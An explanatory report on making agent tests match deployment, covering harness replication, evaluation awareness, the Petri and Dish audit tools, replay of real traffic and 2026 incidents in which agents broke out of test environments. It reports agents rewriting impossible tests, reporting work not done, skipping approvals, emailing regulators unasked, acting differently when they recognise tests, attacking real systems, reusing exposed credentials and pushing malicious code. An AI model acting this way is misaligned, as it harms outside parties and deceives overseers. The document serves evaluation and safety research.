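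A language model can generate replies to unusual tool calls, but this makes the test somewhat less accurate. In *Gecko* (2026), a judge model recognised 96.7% of successful runs when the agent used real tools and 91.3% when a model simulated them. It recognised failed runs equally often with both. The drop is tolerable for rough measurements of capability, but these results don't show whether simulated tools would reproduce a rare fault that leads to harm.

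Suppose the payment company sometimes pays a refund but doesn't confirm it in time. The live agent gets a timeout and tries again, so the customer receives the money twice. This can't happen in the test if the mock always replies immediately. The Singapore guidance lists malformed replies and unavailable tools among the risks for agents, so a mock of a payment service should produce both about as often as the live service does.

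Even the wording of a tool's success message can change a test's result. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested whether agents would send confidential documents to an attacker, and found ten ways his test environment would have distorted the results if he hadn't corrected for them. His agents wrote emails with one tool and sent them with another. The drafting tool originally replied "Task complete", so models that were complying with the attack stopped before sending anything, and their runs looked safe.

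Leong changed the reply to tell the model that the draft was saved and that it should now call the sending tool. This fixed the false "safe" result but may have introduced the opposite error, because the new reply prompts the agent to send. The best wording is whatever the live tool uses. If the shop's refund tool creates a request and needs a second call to release the money, a mock that replies "Refund complete" after the first call could make a dangerous agent look harmless.

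Removing a dangerous tool from the test can also distort the results. In one of Leong's experiments, five of six models saved the attacker's instruction far less often in an earlier session when they had no tool for recalling stored facts, so the attack failed for a reason unrelated to the defence he was testing. Testers who can't run a tool should therefore keep its name and description and connect them to a harmless substitute.

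Service names seem to matter less. Yang and colleagues gave their services invented names, and a pilot study with three models found no statistically significant change in success.

The test also needs a substitute for the customer, usually another language model. In the Singapore–Korea exercise, simulated users sometimes misled the agents by inventing details or asking for extra actions. Yang and colleagues limited their simulated user mainly to answering the agent's questions from a short list of facts. Reviewers found no breach of the simulated user's guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations. The shop could use this kind of simulated customer for most of its tests, but real customers who want refunds also plead, exaggerate and lie. It should add some simulated customers that behave this way, and check those conversations by hand.

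### Checks, retries and outside safeguards

If the live system checks a refund before paying it, the test copy needs the same check in the same place. Ng and colleagues examined 12 public agent systems and found only two that documented requiring evidence beyond the agent's own report before accepting a task as finished, so testers should find out what the live system actually checks. A stricter checker in the test copy would block or correct errors that customers would experience in the live system.

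The graders can be as strict as the testers like, as long as the agent never receives their verdicts. Anthropic's guide describes a refund test in which the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The graders check that the refund went through and the ticket is closed. The guide generally recommends grading results rather than the steps the agent took. Grading the identity check is a sensible exception, because a refund can reach the right person even if the agent never checked who was asking.

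A grader that looks only at which tool the agent used can be badly wrong. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) rescored 258 recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions for an agent. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when success depended on what the agent did with the tool. The rates differed because the users' own tasks often needed the same tool. The shop would make the same mistake if it counted every refund as a forbidden one.

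Shaw also audited an older test harness and found that 39 of its 43 attacks had never reached the agent. The harness planted an attack only if a text field matched one of four fixed phrases, and otherwise did nothing and gave no warning. He recommends refusing to start a test unless the planted text is somewhere the agent will read, the attacker's goal is possible and the user's ordinary task can be completed. The shop can also check the test copy by issuing one forbidden refund by hand. If the refund doesn't appear in the mock's records, or the grader doesn't flag it, a clean result isn't evidence that the agent avoids forbidden refunds. Ending a test too soon can also hide failures. Leong's companion paper, *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), reports a model whose failure rate fell to almost zero when the conversation ended on a tool's reply, without another message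 from the user.

Some safety checks never apply because the agent doesn't get far enough in the task. The Singapore and Korean institutes marked these "NA" and reported how many there were. In Korea's setup, two models each passed about 60% of the safety checks that applied, but this was 217 of 365 checks for one model and 28 of 47 for the other, because 82% of the second model's checks were NA. A high NA rate can mean a weak model, but if the live agent handles the same tasks well, the likelier cause is a broken tool or a missing file.

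The easiest way to reproduce the runtime is to keep the production code's retries and time limits. Testers also need to separate faults in the test equipment from faults the live agent would face. Yang and colleagues discard and repeat runs interrupted by temporary failures of the model provider or the test computers, but count malformed tool calls and exhausted budgets as agent failures. The shop can follow the same rule, provided it keeps the payment timeouts it added deliberately. If failures cluster at certain hours or on one machine, the test equipment is probably the cause.

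Safeguards outside the harness are easy to forget because no file in the shop's code lists them. The model's provider may filter messages, and the payment company may block suspicious refunds. Ng and colleagues' classification can help testers find these safeguards by separating those that act before an action, detect trouble during or after it, correct the damage, or set fixed limits whatever the model does. If the payment company can reverse a suspicious refund within an hour, the test should measure how many wrong refunds the agent makes and how many remain after the reversals. If the company won't provide its monitor, the shop can report only the first number. A home-made monitor would be a poor substitute because it would catch and miss different refunds from the real one, in unknown ways.

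The reasoning setting takes one line to copy, and leaving it at the wrong default can invalidate a test. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later. Neither this change, the memory bug nor the 25-word limit affected the API, so testing the bare model would not have revealed any of them. If testers don't know the live setting, they can run a sample at two or three settings and report the range of results.

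The test budget should match a production chat's, including the limit on turns. It should also allow for repeat attempts, because a dishonest customer who gets a forbidden refund in 2% of chats has a 33% chance of getting at least one in 20 independent chats. If many test runs end exactly at the limit, that suggests the budget is too small, unless live chats do the same.

### The refund agent's inventory

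The shop might end up with the following inventory. The last column is the most useful for readers of the results because it lists the claims that the test can't support.

| Part | Live system | Test copy | Known difference | Conclusion ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | One agent; an employee takes over suspected fraud | Same code and version | The run ends at the handover | Handovers end well |
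| Context and memory | Chat and notes from earlier chats | Same software, with invented notes | Notes cover three earlier chats at most | The agent is safe with long-standing customers |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, email | Real order software; mock payment company and email server | The payment mock never times out | The agent won't pay twice after a timeout |
| Operational knowledge | System prompt and refund policy | Exact copies | The shop revises the policy monthly | The agent will follow the next version |
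| Sandboxing | Access to three services only | Same settings, inside a closed network | The closed network blocks all outside traffic | The live sandbox keeps data from outsiders |
| Permissions | An employee approves refunds over $100 | Same rule, with a scripted approver | The script approves everything | Employees stop most wrong refunds |
| Verification | Order check and tool log | Same, plus graders that read the payment records | Graders find errors the live checks miss | The shop would notice these errors itself |
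| Runtime | Three retries; chats can resume days later | Same retries; pauses of up to two hours | No overnight pauses | The agent is safe when a customer returns the next day |
| Outside safeguards | Provider's filter and payment company's fraud monitor | Provider's filter only | No fraud monitor | This share of wrong refunds would be paid |
| Reasoning setting | Medium | Medium | None | None, as long as the setting stays the same |
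| Budget | 30 turns a chat, any number of chats | 30 turns, one chat per customer | No repeat attempts | A persistent customer can't get a forbidden refund |

This test is still useful because it can support a claim such as "in single chats, with every approval granted and no fraud monitor, the agent issued forbidden refunds at this rate". The shop could remove the timeout gap in an afternoon by adding timeouts to the mock. The fraud monitor depends on another company and may never be available for testing.

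### What to keep when a full copy is impossible

Few testers can reproduce every part of the agent, so they need to decide what to reproduce first. The most important parts are those that the harm they are testing for would have to pass through. Testers can find these parts by writing out the steps from the cause of the harm to the damage.

Testing for forbidden refunds requires the original or a carefully checked substitute for each part involved in a refund: the customer's message, the instructions and memory the model reads, the model, the refund tool, the $100 rule, the employee's approval and the payment company. The email tool can be crude, since it only sends the confirmation. If the shop were worried about leaks of customer data, the email tool and the notes from earlier chats would matter most, and a rough payment mock would be enough.

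Leong tested 21 commercial models for an attack that begins when an agent retrieves a malicious document, but the test's document collection was empty, so the attack could not begin. The result seemed reassuring but didn't hold once he added the document. He now counts a reassuring result as valid only if the agent can retrieve the malicious document through the channel it uses at the time of the attack.

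The route also helps when one of its parts is unavailable, because testers can try the extremes of how that part might behave. The shop can run the test once with an approver who grants every request and once with one who refuses them all. If the agent pays 12 forbidden refunds per 1,000 chats in the first case and 3 in the second, and the test otherwise matches production, the live rate is probably between the two. The shop can't skip the second run by subtracting the refunds an approver would have refused from the first result, because an agent whose $300 request is refused might try three payments of $100.

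This rule works only for harms that testers have thought of, and it misses parts that are off the route but still change behaviour, as the unused tool did in Leong's experiment. As a precaution, testers can restore the original versions of the simplified parts in a small sample of runs. If the agent behaves differently, at least one of those parts affects its behaviour.

How closely the test setup should match the deployed agent depends on the stakes. The Singapore guidance advises evaluators to consider how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, and to test higher-risk systems in more depth. If the shop capped all refunds at $20, it could reasonably accept most of the gaps in its inventory. If the agent could refund thousands of dollars without approval, the shop should at least close the gaps for timeouts and repeat attempts before customers use the agent.

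## Making test situations resemble real use

A test can run on an exact copy of the production harness and still look like a test. Suppose the online shop copies its refund agent perfectly, but every simulated customer writes in tidy paragraphs, has exactly one order and wants a refund just over the $100 limit. A capable model may infer that the customer isn't real and handle the chat more carefully than usual. If it does, the test won't show the shop how the agent treats real customers.

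Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of it. Some cues come from the environment, such as a tool result that looks fake or a user who behaves oddly, and better simulation can remove them. Other cues come from the task itself. People rarely give models a chance to sabotage their own replacements, for example, so a model that gets one has reason to suspect a test however good the simulation is. This suspicion matters less if real users set such tasks as often as testers do, because the model would be just as suspicious in deployment.

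Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that artificially strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested. Safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In other work the paper cites, adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. A third group found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

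A test can overstate or understate how well a model behaves in production. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

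### Measuring evaluation awareness

The most direct evidence that a model recognises a test is what it writes. Souly and colleagues had another model scan transcripts for mentions of being tested, then checked the flagged ones by hand. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in 36.3% of their sabotage tests, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These rates are a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier trained on internal activations could tell test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. The measured rate also depends on how much of the reasoning testers can read, and some developers provide only summaries.

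Testers can instead show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Li and colleagues do this with up to five questions per transcript, chosen separately for each model, and score each transcript by the share of answers that are "evaluation". They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Across 746 transcripts and 12 models, the values ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

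Both the questions and the real transcripts can bias this measure. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. In a separate experiment, the identity of the model that produced a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. All the judges rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Nobody has checked whether models answer these questions honestly.

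Realism win rate uses pairs of transcripts. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, give a judge model one transcript from a test and one from real use, ask which is more realistic, and repeat this with many real transcripts:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the test ÷ all pairs

When a judge compares a test transcript with a real one and has to pick out the test, an error rate of 50% means it can't tell them apart, while 5% means it identifies the test 19 times out of 20. Comparing pairs helps because models also mistake real use for testing. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts, it sometimes confidently labelled real Claude Code sessions as tests.

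A low win rate doesn't prove that the target noticed anything during the test, because the judge reads both transcripts in full afterwards and knows that one is fake. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats such prompted recognition as probably closer to an upper bound on awareness, and the target's unprompted remarks as the lower bound.

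The win rate also depends on the comparison transcripts. If the real ones are all routine programming, a judge can identify the test by choosing the more dramatic transcript. A weak judge can produce a misleadingly high rate. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose tests over real transcripts 66% of the time before anyone had made the tests more realistic. A high rate is therefore reassuring only if the judge is good at spotting tests.

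### How Petri and Dish run an audit

Most of the experiments on realism use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025. Anthropic has since handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. Petri uses three models. The auditor receives a short scenario description, called a seed instruction, and acts it out. It plays the user, writes the system prompt, and invents the tools and their results. The target is the model under test. A judge then scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user.

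An auditor needs only a paragraph of instructions to start a new test. But it has to improvise a whole workplace, and the details it invents can reveal that the situation is a test.

Dish, an add-on built by Meridian Labs and AISI, replaces much of that improvisation with a real product. Meridian Labs' *Dish* describes how it runs the target inside Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, the command-line versions of three companies' coding agents. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* covers the mechanics. An audit goes like this:

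1. The tester chooses a harness, the three models and a seed instruction. The tester can also supply a container holding a real code repository.
2. The harness starts inside the container with its own system prompt and tools.
3. The harness adds details of its surroundings to the conversation, such as the working directory and date. Dish catches these and lets the auditor rewrite any that contradict the scenario, before the target receives them.
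4. The auditor sends a message as the user, and the target replies or calls one of the product's tools.
5. Dish intercepts most tool calls, and the auditor writes the results. Planning tools, such as a to-do list, run normally.
6. The auditor continues the conversation, or rolls it back to try another approach, until it ends the audit.
7. The judge scores the transcript.

In plain Petri, the auditor can give the target a tool for emailing a regulator, or a system prompt telling it to pursue a goal at any cost. In Dish, the auditor can't write the system prompt, create tools or put words at the start of the target's reply, so it has to create the same temptation through user messages and tool results, which won't work for some scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* therefore recommends plain Petri for testing specific hypotheses and comparing many models, and Dish for measuring how a deployed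 coding agent behaves.

Dish copies the product's prompts and tool definitions, but the environment those tools act on is still largely simulated. If the target deletes a file, the auditor has to keep track of the deletion. Dish also can't show whether the product's sandbox would have stopped a dangerous command that Dish intercepted.

### Experiments on realism

Before Dish, Kissane and colleagues tried giving Petri's auditor real material to work from. They wrote five scenarios in which the target had to fix a bug, but no code could pass one of the tests. The user asked the target not to change the tests. Rewriting the impossible test anyway is a form of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the work. They ran each scenario ten times per setup, with Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge.

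Using a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged tests as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a richer environment is harder for the auditor to track. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

The same material did little for a more dramatic scenario, in which the target learned that it would be shut down and could prevent it, and the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more plausible detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and also adding the real material raised it to only 19.3%. The task itself was the main sign that the scenario was a test. Kissane and colleagues found a similar bias when they compared real conversations with one another. The judge tended to mistake harmful requests from real users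 for tests.

Ahlqvist and colleagues studied Dish together with critique refinement, a technique that revises the auditor's actions before the target receives them. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a separate copy of the target model explains what makes the draft look like a test. The auditor then revises the draft, and another copy of the target model picks the more realistic version. In the main experiment, four drafts went through this process twice, and the winners were compared in a knockout tournament. The table gives realism win rates as percentages. The first two columns cover 149 varied scenarios, and the last two cover 24 coding scenarios, half of them rewordings of the other half.

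| Target | Petri | With critique refinement | Petri, coding | With Dish, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Only the Dish gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Critique refinement reduced how often targets said they were being tested, but Dish didn't. In the coding scenarios, using Dish and critique refinement together gave the highest win rate for every target, but GPT-5.5 still identified the audit in about 91% of pairs.

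Part of the remaining gap comes from the scenarios, which include situations such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere. To remove that cue, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even then, the best win rate from either technique alone stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had done much better on ordinary tasks with earlier models and a harness modelled on Claude Code. Most of the models they tested did worse than chance at identifying the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time. Newer models may be better at identifying simulations, but the two studies also used different setups and transcripts.

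Critique refinement took about as much computing as letting the auditor run for 235 turns instead of 30. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used that computing for extra turns instead, the worst behaviour they found was more severe, but the audits were less realistic. They suggest using more turns to find as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, and refinement if testers worry that models are gaming the test.

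Refinement also made audits less likely to test what they were meant to test, since the easiest way to make a sabotage test realistic is to leave out the sabotage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for following the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with GPT-5.5 as the target, and fell less with the other targets. Realism still improved in the audits that stayed on topic. A model helping to revise its own test could also deliberately leave cues in it. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't investigate it.

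### When realism rises and behaviour doesn't change

It is tempting to read the unchanged reward-hacking rate as proof that the older, less realistic tests were fine. That may be true, but the result is also what testers would expect if they had made too little progress to see a difference. Let q be the chance that the target recognises the test, u₁ its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and u₀ its rate when it doesn't. Then

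measured rate = q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₀

A more realistic test lowers q, which changes the measured rate by the drop in q multiplied by (u₀ − u₁). This change is close to zero if the model behaves the same either way or if q hardly drops.

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If better simulation lowers the share of tests it recognises, q, from 95% to 67%, the measured rate of misbehaviour rises from 2.4% to 4.6%. In 50 audits, that is about one case against two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A realism win rate can't be used as q, because judges compare transcripts side by side and target models don't. Kissane and colleagues had 50 audits per setup, so the 95% interval around a difference could extend as far as 20 percentage points either way. They also point out that some models might change their behaviour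 only when almost certain that they are, or aren't, in a test.

Making a scenario more realistic can also change it in other ways. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that sent unrealistic auditor actions back for rewriting, plus manual edits to the seed instructions. Together they cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Most rates of misbehaviour stayed about the same, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and found that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane details, and some target models missed them. A drop like this could offset a rise in misbehaviour caused by models suspecting a test less often, leaving the measured total unchanged.

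A change in behaviour is just as hard to interpret. With critique refinement, the judge's overall score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, much of GPT-5.5's score came from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to contact. The realistic audits never produced that combination. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the original audits but went along with similar harm when it was part of routine work. Opus 4.8 sometimes skipped approval steps in long jobs or reported work it hadn't done. These results are useful because the situations were more realistic, but they don't show what Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 does when it believes nobody is testing it.

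Testers can rule out some explanations for a result by recording whether the target found the opportunity to misbehave, and by changing the cues while keeping the scenario the same.

Plain Petri makes the second of these difficult because the auditor invents new files, tools and users in every run, so five runs of one seed instruction are more like five different tests on the same theme. An environment blueprint fixes these details in advance. One model writes a short story about how the harm could happen, and a reviewer model checks that it is plausible. The first model then turns the story into a system prompt, a set of tools, a description of the files and a plan for the auditor. The auditor still plays the user and supplies tool results, but it has much less to invent.

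In a trial on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, researchers ran 16 code-sabotage scenarios five times each with blueprints and five times without. The blueprints kept the files and the user's manner nearly the same across repeats. None of the 160 audits contained clear sabotage. The model plainly said it was in a test in three audits without blueprints and none with them, a difference too small to show that blueprints make tests more realistic. With blueprints, though, a tester who finds misbehaviour in one run of five can more confidently attribute it to the model's own variation.

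### Replaying real conversations

Test designers can start from real situations instead of trying to make invented ones more convincing. OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in July 2026, has an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues run an automated search through the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They then write a grading prompt for each kind, new or already known, and use the measured rate as their forecast for the released model. After release, they check the forecast by applying the same graders to real traffic.

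The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded employees' chats, temporary chats and chats from users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded API, Codex and business traffic, so its forecasts provide little evidence about the long, tool-heavy jobs that most concern testers of agents.

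Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome. Even a forecast of no change would do so, and the simulation did not clearly beat it. The method is more useful for predicting the direction of larger changes, with an accuracy of 92%, or 84% when behaviours that the older test prompts didn't cover are included. The automated search would also have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, though this is only one behaviour and a fairly common one.

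Errors from an imperfect copy of the environment sometimes cancelled errors from changes in what users ask for, so a forecast can be accurate even when the simulation is poor. Rates also drifted while a model was in service, typically by more than they changed between models, although system prompt updates may explain part of this. Because the simulation generates only one reply, it can't capture how a user would have reacted or how the conversation would have continued.

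Replay triggers much less evaluation awareness than conventional tests do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, many of them with users who were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The researchers also measured how often the model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test and how often it reasoned about how overseers would judge its answer. On all three measures, the rate in conversations simulated by replay was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic.

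In that comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations in which it had also written the earlier replies. In a test before release, a new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote them. Li and colleagues found that the original model still influenced the scores after they regenerated the last nine messages, so the older model's style could affect whether a new one suspects a test. The effect may be small between two versions from the same company, but it could be larger when an outside tester replays one company's conversations through another's model.

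### Simulating tools in agent sessions

Replaying an agent's session is harder because the new model may run a command that the old one never tried. Testers can't let an unreleased model loose on live systems to see what happens, since it might do the very damage they want to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to write the tool results, and tested this on the 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator four aids:

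- the original session, so that identical commands could return identical results, including the original errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no network
- a searchable store of real tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To check the simulation, a GPT-5.4 judge was shown a real and a simulated final turn and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated turn 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 reran its own sessions this way, it also misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

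This is the strongest evidence so far that testers can replay agent sessions, though the conditions were unusually favourable. The sessions all came from a subset for which OpenAI had the complete code. Williams and colleagues also tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might find cues that this one missed. Simulated results can also be realistic but wrong. For example, a simulated database might return "not found" for a record that exists, and the agent's next step could depend on that result.

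### Tasks from developers' sessions

Companies can also turn past sessions into tasks that agents attempt from the beginning. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta, using the exact requests developers had typed into a coding assistant and the code changes developers then approved and merged. For each task, they removed the change from the current codebase, gave an agent the original request, and ran tests that should fail without the change and pass with it.

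Much of the work was discarding bad tasks. A classifier removed requests that tests can't check, such as those for explanations. Another model discarded tests unrelated to the change. The team also removed requests that mentioned the original change by number, because an agent could have looked up the answer in Meta's internal tools. This left 132 tasks from tens of thousands of code changes. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them, and the top three were within about one percentage point of each other, too close to rank.

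The requests differ noticeably from those in public benchmarks. Developers use internal names without explaining them, refer to earlier changes, and ask the agent to copy a pattern from elsewhere in the code, which invented users would rarely do.

Jha and colleagues used only sessions in which the developer made a single request, which leaves out a lot of real work. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, built tasks from longer sessions and are releasing 242 of these tasks publicly. In 87.6% of their tasks, the user added, clarified or revised a requirement after the first message. They combine everything the user eventually asked for into one complete statement. This makes the tasks fair to grade and covers more of the real job, but the agent never has to respond to a user who changes their mind. Neither benchmark would detect an agent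 that ignores a correction halfway through a session.

Both benchmarks mainly measure capability. Testers could use the same tasks to study behaviour by logging the agent's actions and counting the forbidden ones. Real tasks would remove the strangest cues, though most would give the agent little reason to do anything wrong.

### Invented situations or real traffic

| | Simulated audits, such as Petri and Dish | Replayed traffic |
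|---|---|---|
| Cost | Several model calls per turn, and many more with critique refinement | Up to hundreds of thousands of replies to generate and grade; agent sessions also need stored code and a tool simulator |
| Privacy | Need no user data, except real transcripts for measuring realism | Needs users' conversations and permission to use them |
| Rare events | Can stage them, but can't say how often they happen in real use | Estimates common failures, but misses any too rare for the sample |
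| Who can use it | Anyone with access to the model and a budget | Mainly companies that hold the logs |

Privacy limits outsiders more than cost does. Ahlqvist and colleagues released their software but not the Claude Code sessions they used for comparison, which coworkers had donated for internal use only. Meta can't publish its tasks because they contain its source code. For chat, outsiders can use the public WildChat conversations instead. Williams and colleagues used these to predict which of two models would misbehave more often, and were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, though hiding it from the graders didn't make the forecasts significantly worse.

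It makes sense for developers to use replay to estimate everyday failure rates and simulated audits to look for dangers that ordinary traffic seldom contains. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a method called LURE that combines the two. It replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end, so that the model encounters the unusual situation after a long stretch of real work. The request itself can still reveal that the session is a test, and the results don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use, because testers choose how often the request appears.

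A company that deploys someone else's model can often make its tests more realistic than an outside evaluator can, because it has its own logs. If its privacy terms allow, the online shop could replay last month's refund chats through a new model before switching to it, using the mock payment service instead of the real one. It would still need simulated customers to test frauds nobody has tried yet. If no one sent a forged receipt last month, the replay can't show whether the new model would accept one.

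## Keeping a realistic test away from live systems

If the online shop replays its refund chats with a mock payment company but leaves the live password in the email tool, real customers will get emails confirming refunds that never arrive. The working email tool makes the test more realistic, but it also lets the test affect customers who aren't part of it.

Live tools, working credentials and internet access all make a test both more realistic and riskier. For example, an agent with internet access can look things up and install software as it would in real use, but it can also act on systems the testers don't own. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all disclosed cases in which agents had acted on such systems.

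### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test used ExploitGym, the exercises behind OpenAI's hundredfold result. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its products to measure the most the models could do. The environment had no direct internet access, but agents could install software packages through an internal server, much as programmers do. This realistic feature created the exposure, because the models found an unknown flaw in the server, reached the internet and took solutions to the exercises from Hugging Face's database. The theft showed skill at hacking, but it also made the test scores invalid as a measure of skill at the exercises.

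AISI's agents could reach live systems without escaping the test environment, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models through simulated networks, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

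OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't cover how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. Problems with the prompt can't be the whole cause of the overstepping, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

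Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 cases at nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Even for this setup, that figure is hard to use as a rate because the runs weren't independent. Testers can't reset the internet between runs as they can a sandbox, so one run can affect later ones. One agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had exposed.

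Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding with Irregular, a security company that runs tests for AI developers, left a test environment connected to the internet. Irregular had meant the environment to be sealed, and Claude's prompt stated that it had no internet access. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could search, and the product's usual safeguards were off. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one in four separate runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in Irregular's environment. ComplexDiscovery reports that an incident Meta disclosed also took place in an environment Irregular operated.

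Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than a model failure. It revised that view in September, after concluding that its models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript of another incident, adding clearer signs that the environment wasn't a simulation, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* says OpenAI did the opposite and blamed the model for a badly designed experiment. Harness faults and model faults both seem real. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but a false statement in the prompt doesn't excuse a model that recognises a real company and attacks it anyway.

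Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, which Anthropic disclosed in October. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. The risk came from access to the live web, where submitting a form has consequences. Some cases came from internal use, so artificial test conditions can't explain all of them. Anthropic then cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

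### Choosing which parts to make real

In the hacking tests, agents ran without their usual safeguards and could reach the internet, whether or not the testers knew it. Few claims about an agent require a test that combines the two. A capability test needs the safeguards off, but it can run against a sealed replica. Testing how an agent behaves in use requires something close to the real web, with the product's safeguards on. A sensible default is therefore to seal off any test that lowers the safeguards, and to keep them on in any test that touches live services.

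Anthropic later tested safeguards on the three incidents from Irregular's environment that it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

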